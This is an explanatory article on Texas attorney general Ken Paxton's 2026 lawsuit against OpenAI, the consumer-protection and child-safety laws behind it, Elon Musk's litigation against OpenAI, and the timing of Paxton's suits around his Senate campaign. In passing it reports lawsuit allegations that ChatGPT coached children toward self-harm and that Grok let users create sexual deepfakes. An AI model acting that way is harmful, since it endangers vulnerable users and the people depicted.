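# Ken Paxton's lawsuit against OpenAI, his 2026 Senate campaign and Elon Musk's money

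## The people, the attorney general's office and the election-money rules

On Friday 23 October 2026, Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He filed in the district court of Collin County, north of Dallas, and accused them of deceiving Texans about ChatGPT's safety and of breaking a state law on children's use of online services. Paxton was the Republican candidate for the US Senate, and the election was eleven days away. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reported the filing for the Texas Tribune that afternoon and noted that Elon Musk, the billionaire "fueling" Paxton's campaign, competes with Altman in AI. The case drew attention as politics as well as law because Paxton was using the state's legal power against a business rival of his main outside backer.

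Paxton has been attorney general since 2015. The Texas House of Representatives impeached him in May 2023 over accusations that he abused his office to help a real-estate developer and campaign donor, and the state Senate acquitted him that September. Tony Buzbee, who defended him at the impeachment trial, is now one of the outside counsel (private lawyers hired to conduct a case for the state) in the suit against OpenAI. Paxton lost the U.S. Senate race on 3 November 2026.

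Paxton's opponent was James Talarico, a Democrat and former public-school teacher who first won a seat in the Texas House in 2018. Talarico has no part in the lawsuit, but the outside money behind Paxton was meant to defeat him.

Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, and became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. The board fired him in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Paxton's petition, the document that opens a civil lawsuit in a Texas court, names Altman personally along with several OpenAI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), a summary on a small news site.

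Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was another of OpenAI's founders and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman and OpenAI in federal court in California. His complaint, *Elon Musk v. Samuel Altman* (2024), alleged fraud, racketeering and breach of contract. His AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok.

### What a Texas attorney general can do to a company

The attorney general of Texas is an elected lawyer who represents the state and can sue companies in its name. Against technology companies, Paxton usually uses the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), a 1973 consumer-protection law that forbids false, misleading or deceptive acts in trade.

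The attorney general's office can investigate a company before going to court. Under the DTPA, part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, its consumer protection division may do so when it has reason to believe that the company is breaking the law, or when it reasonably thinks that an inquiry would serve the public interest. It can require a written report under oath, question people under oath, and serve a civil investigative demand, which requires the company to produce documents by a set date. A company that objects has at most 20 days to ask a judge to narrow the demand or set it aside. Destroying or hiding documents to avoid compliance is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, describes a demand from May 2026, when Paxton was investigating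 whether Meta had misled buyers of its AI glasses about the use of their private data.

The division needs little more to sue. It must have reason to believe that someone has violated the DTPA or is about to, and it must judge that a suit would be in the public interest. It must also contact the company at least seven days before suing and describe the alleged conduct in general terms, unless it believes that the company would destroy records or evade service, or that there is an emergency. If Paxton's office followed the seven-day rule, it contacted OpenAI by 16 October and was preparing the case at least a week before the public learned of it.

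The state can sue under the DTPA without an injured customer as plaintiff. A private person who sues must show that he relied on a listed deceptive practice and was harmed by it, but the state maintains that it has to show neither. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) quotes a recurring statement in the state's petitions that Texas "is not required to allege injuries" when it asks for civil penalties. On that reading, an old interview can be a violation even if no customer ever acted on it, and the state's petition against the gaming platform Roblox went back to a blog post from 2009. Bracewell and Syed belong to a firm that defended Google against Texas, so they are likely to stress how far the state stretches the law. But the text of the DTPA supports the state on injury, since the section that authorises its suits does not require any.

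A more important limit in a case about a chatbot and deaths is that the DTPA, with narrow exceptions, does not apply to claims for bodily injury or death. Texas can cite deaths, as its petition does, but it has to prove deception.

A court may award the state up to $10,000 for each violation, and up to $250,000 more if the conduct was calculated to take money or property from a consumer aged 65 or over. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2140* cut the basic maximum from $20,000 to $10,000 in 2019. The judge or jury setting the amount must consider, among other things, the seriousness of the violation, the company's record and what it would take to deter a repetition.

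The maximum penalty then depends on how a court counts violations, and the penalty section has no rule for that. If a court treated a misleading assurance as one violation for each of 100,000 Texan users, the ceiling would be $1 billion. Bracewell and Syed note that the state seeks money for harm across Texas without tying the figure to particular customers or purchases, and that technology companies tend to settle before the penalties are litigated. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024 and Google for $1.375 billion in 2025, in cases largely about biometric data.

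The state can also ask for an injunction, a court order that requires or forbids specified conduct. The state doesn't have to post a bond, and a company cannot end the case by stopping the conduct after a warning. The penalty for violating a DTPA injunction is small, at most $10,000 per violation and $50,000 in total, but an injunction can restrict the product itself. Paxton asked for one that would keep minors in Texas from using ChatGPT and hold back new models until an outside evaluator had approved them.

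The state may sue a company wherever it has done business, and it often chooses small rural counties, as when it sued Roblox in King County (population about 265). Paxton sued OpenAI in Collin County, a large suburban county that he represented in the legislature before 2015. But he had also sued the company behind Snapchat there earlier, under the same two laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*.

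Companies have had some success against such suits on preliminary grounds. In January 2025 a Texas appeals court held that Google's employees had not made the company subject to Texas jurisdiction by directing the disputed statements "from afar". TikTok got its case moved from Galveston to Travis County, where Austin is. It has also argued that people who use a free service are not "consumers" under the DTPA, which would matter for the free version of ChatGPT. An intermediate appeals court turned TikTok down in January 2026, and the Texas Supreme Court had not considered the argument when Bracewell and Syed wrote a month later.

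### The SCOPE Act

The other law in the case is the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, which the legislature passed in 2023 and which took effect in September 2024. It is also part of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*. A covered service must have users register their age when they open an account. Users who register as under 18, or whose parents report that they are, become "known minors". Unless a verified parent decides otherwise, the service may not sell known minors' personal information, target advertising at them or let them make purchases. It must also have a strategy for keeping them away from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or drug abuse, and it must give verified parents tools to supervise them.

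A breach is a deceptive practice under the DTPA. Only the attorney general's office can seek penalties, again of up to $10,000 per violation, as it explains in *Securing Children Online Through Parental Empowerment (“SCOPE”) Act*. Parents may ask a court for a declaration or an injunction but not money.

It is doubtful that the SCOPE Act covers ChatGPT. Apart from one section on publishers of sexual material, the act applies only to a service that meets three conditions. The service must connect users so that they can interact socially with each other, let them create a public or semi-public profile, and let them post content that other users can see. The attorney general's summary gives message boards, chat rooms and video channels as examples. ChatGPT users ordinarily interact only with a program, so Texas will have to identify features that let users interact with each other, or persuade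 a judge to read the conditions loosely.

The petition's complaint about age also fits the SCOPE Act poorly. According to Bot Mutiny, the lack of any way to verify age is a central complaint in this part of the petition, but the Act requires most services only to register a user's age, not to check it. Providers must verify age if they knowingly publish material of which more than a third is sexual content harmful to minors. The DTPA claim does not share these weaknesses, because a false assurance of safety can be deceptive on any kind of service.

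### How money reaches a Senate race

Federal law limits how much a donor may give to a candidate but hardly restricts gifts to groups that support the candidate. In 2025 and 2026, an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules. The primary and general election count separately, so a donor may give a candidate up to $7,000 for the two.

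A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. It may take money from individuals and, as the FEC notes, from corporations and unions. Two court decisions in 2010, *Citizens United v. FEC* and *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, made super PACs possible. The judges reasoned that independent spending does not corrupt a candidate, because he has not arranged it and so has no favor to return. That reasoning may not hold when the candidate knows who is paying, but the law assumes it does.

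A super PAC's advertisements must be independent of the candidate, because the law treats a coordinated advertisement as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* gives a three-part test, and an advertisement is coordinated only if it meets all three parts. First, someone other than the candidate or his campaign must have paid for it. Second, it must have a certain kind of content; for example, an advertisement qualifies if it names a Senate candidate and runs in his state within 90 days of the election. Third, there must have been a certain kind of contact; for example, the candidate's side asked for the advertisement, took a material part in decisions about its audience or timing, or shared campaign plans in a substantial discussion. Information passed through a shared consultant or a recent former employee can also count. No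 formal agreement is needed.

The exceptions are broad. A super PAC may use anything public, including the candidate's speeches, press releases and website, without triggering most of the contact standards. A consulting firm may work for both the candidate and the super PAC if a written "firewall" policy keeps the two teams from sharing information. A candidate may answer a group's questions about his policies as long as he and the group do not discuss his campaign's plans or needs. The test does not cover door-to-door canvassing, because the FEC advised a Texas group in 2024 that canvassing is not a "public communication".

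The coordination test examines contact about advertising. If a donor asked an attorney general to sue a competitor and didn't mention the campaign, that conversation would not make the donor's advertisements coordinated. Filing a lawsuit in return for money would be a quid pro quo, an official act exchanged for something of value, which is a matter for bribery law.

Super PACs must disclose their spending and every donor of more than $200, according to the Institute for Free Speech's *Campaign Finance Fact Sheet for Journalists* (2017). They do this in periodic reports. The last regular report before the 2026 election was due on 22 October and covered only the period up to 14 October, and the next was not due until 3 December. In the final weeks before the vote, super PACs must report large advertising purchases within 24 hours, but those reports need not name the donors whose money paid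 for them.

Super PACs can also give money to each other. The law firm Caplin & Drysdale's *2025-2026 Federal Contribution Limits* lists candidates, parties and traditional PACs as recipients to which a super PAC may not contribute, but it does not list other super PACs. For example, a donor could give $10 million to Super PAC A on 1 October, and a few days later A could give $8 million to Super PAC B, which buys television time for a Senate candidate. The $3,500 limit would not apply at any point. B's report would name A as the source of the $8 million, and only A's report would name the donor, so a reader would need both reports to connect the donor to B. If A had also taken $10 million from other people, even both reports would not show whose money B spent. If the donor had given on 20 October instead, neither report would have had to show the money until a month after the election.

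### Soundness, timing and influence

The suit raises three questions that are easy to confuse but need separate answers: whether its claims are sound, why Paxton's office filed it when it did, and whether a donor influenced the decision.

Whether the lawsuit is sound depends on the two statutes and on what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT, not on who profits from the suit or whether Paxton filed it to win votes. The SCOPE Act is a weak fit for ChatGPT, but that doesn't prove a bad motive, since Paxton's office had used the same two laws together before.

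The approaching election is an obvious explanation for the lawsuit's timing, but similar lawsuits by other states could also explain it. According to Bot Mutiny, eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached children to harm themselves. Texas sued nine days later, and an attorney general who wasn't running for office might have done the same. Even if Paxton did choose the date with voters in mind, he could have done so without any donor asking him to.

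Influence is the hardest of the three to establish. It requires a link between the donor and the decision, such as a request, a promise or an understanding. Large gifts followed by a suit that helps the giver are consistent with such a link, but also with Musk simply backing a politician whose habits already suited him. Texas's treatment of Musk's own product, Grok, is more informative. Klibanoff observed that Grok had been criticized for letting users make "deepfake" pornography from photographs, including photographs of children, and that California's attorney general had opened an investigation while Texas had taken no action against Musk. That contrast points towards selective enforcement, in which a state applies a law to one party but not to others in a similar position. Showing that Musk had asked for it would take further evidence.

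## Musk's dispute with Altman and OpenAI, 2015 to 2026

Altman, Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Musk gave it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He and Altman have since disputed whether that money came with conditions, and for most of that dispute Musk has also sold a competing product.

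### From co-founder to competitor

By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. OpenAI, which published some of their emails in 2024, says Musk wanted majority ownership, control of the board and the job of chief executive, and then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. The others refused. Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI said at the time that he wanted to avoid a conflict with Tesla's own AI work.

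Musk says he gave to a charity, relying on assurances from Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. He accuses the two men of then using the charity to get rich. In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. At trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reported.

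Musk founded xAI in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became a success, and released Grok that November. xAI took over his social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

### The lawsuit, the $97.4 billion bid and the countersuit

Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024, withdrew the case, and refiled it a few months later in the federal court for northern California, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). That November he expanded the complaint to 26 claims, added Microsoft as a defendant and xAI as a plaintiff, and asked the court to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit business. Adding xAI changed the case because xAI had given OpenAI nothing, so it could complain only as a competitor and not as a donor whose gift to a charity had been misused.

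In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, Fortune (2025) reported. She offered him an early trial instead.

While that request was pending, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion on 10 February 2025 for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Altman rejected the offer within hours, and the board rejected it four days later. The bid could hurt OpenAI even if it failed. To convert, the for-profit company would have had to pay the nonprofit a fair price for giving up control, and a public offer of $97.4 billion made a lower price harder to defend. Musk promised to withdraw the bid if OpenAI remained a charity. OpenAI called the bid a sham. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI later told the court that Musk had tried to recruit Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who did not join.

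OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign" that included the bid. Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the counterclaims, but that August she ruled that they were legally sufficient to proceed, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. She did not decide whether the accusation was true.

OpenAI completed a modified restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept control of the business.

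### The antitrust suit in Texas

Musk's dispute with OpenAI expanded in August 2025, when his companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system so that its assistant, Siri, could pass questions to it. X and xAI alleged that the arrangement was exclusive and illegally shut out other chatbots. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update* describes the theory as a "system-level tie", in which an iPhone user who wanted a chatbot's help through Siri had to use ChatGPT. X and xAI asked for billions of dollars. Constantin (2026) reported in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* that Apple and OpenAI said the arrangement was never exclusive, and that OpenAI called the case more harassment.

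The choice of Texas had little to do with where the events took place, and Apple and OpenAI are both based in California. X and xAI defended Fort Worth mainly by arguing that its court is fast, according to the case history in Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. Judge Mark Pittman was unimpressed and suggested that the companies move their headquarters to Fort Worth if they liked litigating there. But he kept the case there despite objections to the venue.

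In November 2025 Pittman refused to dismiss X and xAI's lawsuit, without ruling on its merits. He thought the defendants' arguments belonged at summary judgment, when a judge can decide a case on the evidence without a trial. He also denied X and xAI's requests for OpenAI's source code, which would be valuable to a competitor, and for a search of the files of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook.

On 14 September 2026 X and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, dropped their claims against Apple "with prejudice", meaning that they cannot refile them. Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that the filing disclosed no terms and that the claims against OpenAI continued. OpenAI made an emergency request to see the settlement, arguing that the terms might undermine the case against it. Pittman refused because he considered the settlement irrelevant to the remaining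 claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

Musk's companies had now settled with Apple, which built ChatGPT into the iPhone, but were still suing OpenAI, whose chatbot competes with Grok. That may only reflect Apple's willingness to settle. Pittman had put the case on a four-week trial docket starting on 19 October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025). It is unclear whether a trial began on schedule, but Paxton sued OpenAI in the docket's first week.

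### Both sides write to attorneys general

Attorneys general were involved in the dispute long before Paxton sued. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, and it had to negotiate its restructuring with the attorneys general of both states because they supervise charities there. In January 2025, a month before the $97.4 billion offer, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, wrote to both attorneys general and asked them to make OpenAI open its charitable assets to outside bidders.

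OpenAI wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware on 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial in California. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried and failed to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain. He also objected that Musk was seeking more than $100 billion from the nonprofit foundation, which OpenAI thought would cripple it. By the eve of the trial, however, Musk was asking that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm. According to the news aggregator Particle News, California's attorney general was reviewing the letter, which is well short of investigating Musk.

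OpenAI was therefore willing to ask state officials to act against a competitor who was also its opponent in court. If Musk had asked Paxton to investigate OpenAI, the request alone would have been no more unusual than Kwon's. But Toberoff's and Kwon's letters became public, and they were addressed to officials who were already overseeing the restructuring. No such letter from Musk to Paxton has come to light, and the Toberoff and Kwon letters are not evidence that one exists.

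### The trial of spring 2026

Musk had commercial reasons for pressing his case, but in January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that it was strong enough to go to a jury. The evidence in his favor included private notes from 2017 in which Brockman worried about professing commitment to the nonprofit. If the founders were running a for-profit company three months later, Brockman wrote, "then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers also found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI break its duties to donors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

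On 24 April, before the trial began, the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims, which left two of the original 26 claims for the jury, Fortune (2026) reported. One was breach of charitable trust, the claim that OpenAI had used gifts for something other than their charitable purpose. The other was unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had kept benefits they had no right to. News outlets' figures for the damages he wanted ranged from $134 billion to $180 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and undo the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

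The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026), so the question was what Musk had known by about the summer of 2021. By then OpenAI had had a for-profit arm for two years. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The Miami Herald reported her saying that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

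Musk therefore won no money and no change to OpenAI. But the jury answered only questions about timing, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to him. Musk then wrote on X that the two had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when they did it. OpenAI can point out that Musk did not sue until he had a competing company, though the jury did not have to consider his motives.

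Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers warned that he might struggle there, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. It is not clear that he has filed the appeal. A losing party ordinarily has to wait until the trial court has dealt with every claim, and some of Musk's were still open, including his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator for those claims (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that a later order of hers left open the possibility that the court would consider them, but also noted her skepticism. She had said after the trial that "there is a lot of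 competition in this particular industry" (Swift, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, 2026).

xAI lost a separate case in June. It had accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, and another federal judge in California dismissed the suit because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI appealed in July.

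### What restrictions on ChatGPT could be worth to Musk

By October 2026, Musk had not won any restriction on OpenAI's business after more than two years of litigation. Paxton requested two restrictions in his petition, a ban on ChatGPT for minors in Texas and a hold on new models. Any benefit to Grok would go to Musk-controlled SpaceX, which owns xAI.

In their 2025 complaint, X and xAI put ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market at 80 percent or more and Grok's at a few percent. Antitrust plaintiffs have a reason to make their opponent look dominant, and the figures were more than a year old when Paxton sued, but they give a rough idea of how much the ban on minors could help Grok. If ChatGPT had 80 percent of users and Grok 3 percent, and young Texans who lost ChatGPT moved to other chatbots in proportion to market share, Grok would gain 3 of every 20, or 15 percent. The rest would go to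 Google and other competitors that had not paid for Paxton's advertising. Texas has roughly 7.5 million residents under 18, but many are too young to use a chatbot and few are likely to pay for one.

A court order holding back OpenAI's new models could be worth far more. AI companies replace their best models every few months, and customers move to whichever company is ahead, so a delay that applied only to OpenAI would give every competitor time to catch up or pull away. Even a delay limited to Texas would be awkward for OpenAI, which sells the same models everywhere. A court might never grant such an order, but OpenAI would still have to spend money and attention fighting it, and some business customers might hesitate in the meantime.

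Paxton's lawsuit also carried risks for Musk. If a court accepted that a chatbot maker must verify ages or submit new models to an outside evaluator, Texas could ask the same of xAI, whose Grok had already drawn complaints over sexualized images. The SCOPE Act fits Musk's companies better than OpenAI because X is a social network. Much of Musk's commercial advantage would therefore depend on Texas not applying the same rules to Grok.

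## Paxton's lawsuits as campaign material, January to October 2026

Musk stood to gain from a suit against OpenAI, but Paxton had his own reasons to file one. He had been running for the Senate since April 2025 and campaigned largely on his lawsuits against companies and governments. His record from earlier in 2026 helps show whether he was already timing lawsuits to help his campaign before Musk put money into the race.

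### The March primary

Paxton was challenging John Cornyn, a senator since 2002, for the Republican nomination. Cornyn raised more money in every quarter, and groups supporting him spent more than $60 million, much of it to remind voters of Paxton's impeachment and divorce. Paxton led in the polls anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Paxton Uses Force of AG’s Office to Counter Cornyn Money Edge* (2026), published the day before the primary, gave much of the credit to free publicity from his state office. The office issued almost two press releases a day in February. It concentrated on promoting Paxton's lawsuits and rarely answered reporters' questions. Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that Paxton had always operated this way and "knows he can get attention through his office".

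Early voting opened on Tuesday 17 February. Paxton's office announced that it would sue several companies that it said enabled the Chinese government to spy on Texans, and by the end of the week it had filed five suits. The first accused TP-Link, a Californian maker of wireless routers, of hiding its connections to China and exposing customers to cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *TP-Link Sued by Texas in First of Several China Spying Suits* (2026). Texas Policy Research's *Texas Files Four Major Lawsuits Against CCP-Linked Companies* lists three more defendants: the drone seller Anzu Robotics, the security-camera company Lorex and the shopping app Temu. On 20 February Paxton sued the clothing retailer Shein over product safety and its handling of customers' data, according to DLA Piper's *Texas AG sues Shein over alleged deceptive practices and data privacy risks* (2026).

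He filed other suits that week on subjects that matter to Republican primary voters. He sued a pediatrician and a hospital that he said had given minors transgender care, an online shop he accused of marketing chest binders to girls, and a utility district connected to an Islamic real-estate development.

Some of these cases had a history unrelated to the primary. The Federal Trade Commission had investigated TP-Link before Texas sued it, and Governor Greg Abbott had already barred Shein from state employees' devices. Paxton still did not have to sue five companies within four days. Grouping the suits did little for the state's legal position but gave him a series of announcements as voting began.

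Two legal opinions are better evidence that Paxton used the office against his opponent. A Texas attorney general's opinion is a non-binding answer to a legal question, usually from a public body or official. Cornyn issued such opinions as attorney general before he entered the Senate. In a 74-page opinion on 19 January, Martin Luther King Jr. Day, Paxton reversed Cornyn's 1999 opinion on race and diversity and concluded that diversity programs in Texas government were broadly unconstitutional. On 10 February he reversed a 2001 opinion that had allowed undocumented migrants to get occupational licenses. His press release named Cornyn and accused him of "rolling out the red carpet for the invasion of our state".

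Nobody had asked for either opinion. Bloomberg found through a public records request that Paxton had issued no other unrequested opinions since taking office in 2015. Robert Heath, who ran the opinion committee under two earlier attorneys general, said he had never seen anyone else issue one. The office's ordinary practice therefore can't explain the two opinions, both of which repeated Paxton's campaign attacks on Cornyn.

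It is less clear that Paxton broke any rule. Texas law forbids using public resources for political advertising, and Paxton has enforced that ban against school districts. But an official act can help a campaign without being an advertisement. Andrew Cates, a Texas government ethics lawyer, called the opinions "suspect, dicey" but would not say they were a misuse of office.

An attorney general's opinion was also at issue in Paxton's impeachment trial. He was acquitted of a charge that he had a friendly state senator request the opinion and then directed his staff to write it so that it would help a campaign donor avoid foreclosure sales. That charge is closer to the question about Musk than anything in the 2026 primary, because it concerned an official act for a donor's benefit.

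### The May runoff

No candidate won a majority on 3 March, so Paxton and Cornyn went to a runoff on 26 May. Representative Wesley Hunt, the third main contender, was eliminated.

In April Paxton sued Houston officials over an ordinance that he said illegally limited cooperation with federal immigration agents (Lotshaw, 2026, *Texas AG Sues Houston Officials Over Sanctuary Policies*). On 20 April Paxton, a Republican candidate, sued ActBlue, the Democrats' main fundraising tool, which many of their candidates use to collect donations online. Fox 26 Houston's *Texas lawsuit targets ActBlue over claims of foreign influence* (2026) reports that he accused it under consumer-protection law of misleading the public about its safeguards against fraudulent and foreign contributions.

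The next month he turned to large American technology companies:

- On 11 May he sued Netflix. According to Mealey's' *Texas Sues Netflix, Alleging Data Sharing Consumer Protection Law Violations* (2026), the state alleged that Netflix said it did not share users' data but passed it to data brokers and advertising companies.
- On 20 May he announced the investigation of Meta's AI glasses.
- On 21 May he sued Meta and its messaging service WhatsApp, alleging that Meta can read almost all of the messages that users believe are private.
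- On 22 May he sued Discord, a messaging app popular with people who play video games. Mealey's' *Texas Sues Discord, Alleges Consumer Protection Law Violations Regarding Safety* (2026) reports the allegation that Discord called itself safe while knowingly making it easy for predators to find children.

Paxton took three of these four actions during early voting in the runoff, which lasted from 18 to 22 May. He beat Cornyn the following Tuesday. In his victory speech he recalled suing some of the world's largest companies and said he would "not stop fighting to protect Texas children from Big Tech" in Washington.

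Paul Cobler examined that claim for The Texas Tribune soon afterwards and found that Paxton's record largely supported it. Cobler also called the litigation a useful campaign tool. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told him that Paxton's team had heard about real harm to children and may have seen it in their own families. But he added, "If the politics of this was bad, maybe they wouldn't do it".

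### The suits and the voting calendar

Paxton's opponent was Talarico by the time he sued OpenAI in October. Klibanoff described the case as the latest in a "flurry" of suits against Big Tech and other corporations. She wrote that in the past year Paxton had sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox.

Early voting opened on 17 February for the primary, on 18 May for the runoff and on 19 October for the general election. The table compares those dates with the known 2026 filing dates of Paxton's suits against technology companies and online retailers. It is incomplete, especially for the summer.

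| Filed in 2026 | Company | What Texas alleged | Days from the start of early voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Snap | Called an addictive app safe for children | 6 before |
| 17 February | TP-Link | Hid its connections to China | Same day |
| 17–20 February | Anzu Robotics, Lorex, Temu | Deceived customers while tied to the Chinese Communist Party | 0 to 3 after |
| 20 February | Shein | Misled customers about products and data | 3 after |
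| 11 May | Netflix | Misled users about sharing their data | 7 before |
| 21 May | Meta and WhatsApp | Misled users about private messages | 3 after |
| 22 May | Discord | Misled parents about children's safety | 4 after |
| 23 October | OpenAI | Misled Texans about ChatGPT's safety | 4 after |

Paxton filed all ten suits within seven days of the start of an early voting period. Those windows make up 42 of the 296 days from 1 January to 23 October, or about a seventh. If he had filed at random over those 296 days, one or two of the ten suits would be expected to fall within the windows.

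Missing cases could weaken the pattern but are unlikely to remove it. If Paxton had filed ten more suits of this kind, all at other times of the year, half of the total would still fall within a week of the start of early voting. A much larger number of missing suits is implausible, because Cobler counted at least two dozen against large technology companies over five years.

This is not statistical proof. A seven-day limit is easy to choose after seeing the dates, and a stricter one would exclude Snap and Netflix. The suits were also not independent, because Paxton's office planned the five China cases as a series. If those five count as one decision, the table contains only six decisions.

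A count of all his lawsuits by month is less informative. News outlets and law firms give dates for at least ten suits in February, two in April, three in May and one in October. One of the February suits was against Bexar County, where San Antonio is, over public money for immigrants' lawyers (Texas Public Radio, *Texas AG Paxton sues Bexar County over immigration legal defense fund*, 2026). Eight of the ten came in the first four days of early voting. But February also looks busy partly because Bloomberg searched it closely for political uses of the office, and nobody seems to have done the same for July or August. A proper comparison would need every press release that Paxton's office issued in 2026.

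The office's older press releases cast doubt on one part of Bloomberg's case, the rate of almost two releases a day, because the office also published heavily when no vote was near. The Texas Attorney General's *Press releases* for early September 2025 include two from a single day, one about the Democratic politician Beto O'Rourke and one about displaying the Ten Commandments in schools. The office also announced a suit against a Big Tech company at around that time. In August it had announced a suit against the drug maker Eli Lilly and an agreement with Kellogg's to remove artificial dyes from its cereals. Paxton was already a candidate, but the primary was half a year away. The volume of publicity in February 2026 may therefore have been normal for him, and the grouping of the lawsuits is better evidence of electoral timing.

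A case can be legitimate even if its timing helps a campaign. An attorney general's office usually investigates for months, and once it has enough evidence it can choose among many filing dates. Paxton opened an investigation of Discord, for example, in December 2024, before he was a Senate candidate, and sued 17 months later, four days before the runoff.

The ActBlue suit looks more like campaign material. Paxton dropped it after losing in November, and The Washington Post listed it among five abandoned "culture war" cases, according to Raw Story's *Ken Paxton quietly abandons his MAGA crusades after humiliating Senate loss* (2026). None of the five was against a technology company. The Post included no explanation from Paxton, who may have expected his Democratic successor to end those cases anyway.

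The pattern existed by February, which matters when assessing Musk's influence. A Paxton suit against a large technology company in the first week of early voting was predictable from his conduct in the primary and the runoff. The election calendar does not explain why he chose OpenAI and left xAI alone.

### His record before the campaign

Paxton was suing technology companies well before he ran for the Senate. In June 2024, ten months before he announced his campaign, he set up a team to enforce privacy law against them. That September he settled with a healthcare company over claims about its generative AI that he said were misleading. He sued TikTok in October 2024 and again in January 2025. The December 2024 investigation that included Discord covered 15 companies, among them Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate characters and companions.

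The two largest settlements also began as ordinary enforcement. The $1.4 billion settlement with Meta, in July 2024, concerned a facial-recognition program the company had already shut down. Paxton's office called it the largest settlement a single state had ever won in its own lawsuit. Google's settlement, which Paxton announced in October 2025, was about the same size and concerned tracking users' data without their permission. The money goes to the state treasury, with Meta paying over several years.

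"He's also been winning," Joanna Forster, a partner at Crowell & Moring, told Cobler. Forster advises large technology companies, which gives her some reason to make Paxton sound dangerous. But $2.8 billion from two companies is hard to dismiss, and those results would have given him good reason to keep suing even without a Senate race.

The settlements are weaker evidence about how the OpenAI case might go. Meta and Google paid to end their cases, so neither settlement shows that the state would have won at trial. The Meta case also rested on a 2009 law that specifically forbids collecting biometric data, such as face scans, without consent. Paxton has to rely on broader law against OpenAI, the DTPA, and on the SCOPE Act, which may not cover ChatGPT. But he was already stretching the DTPA before the February suits. Bracewell and Syed wrote on 6 February that he was increasingly using it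 in cases far from traditional consumer protection.

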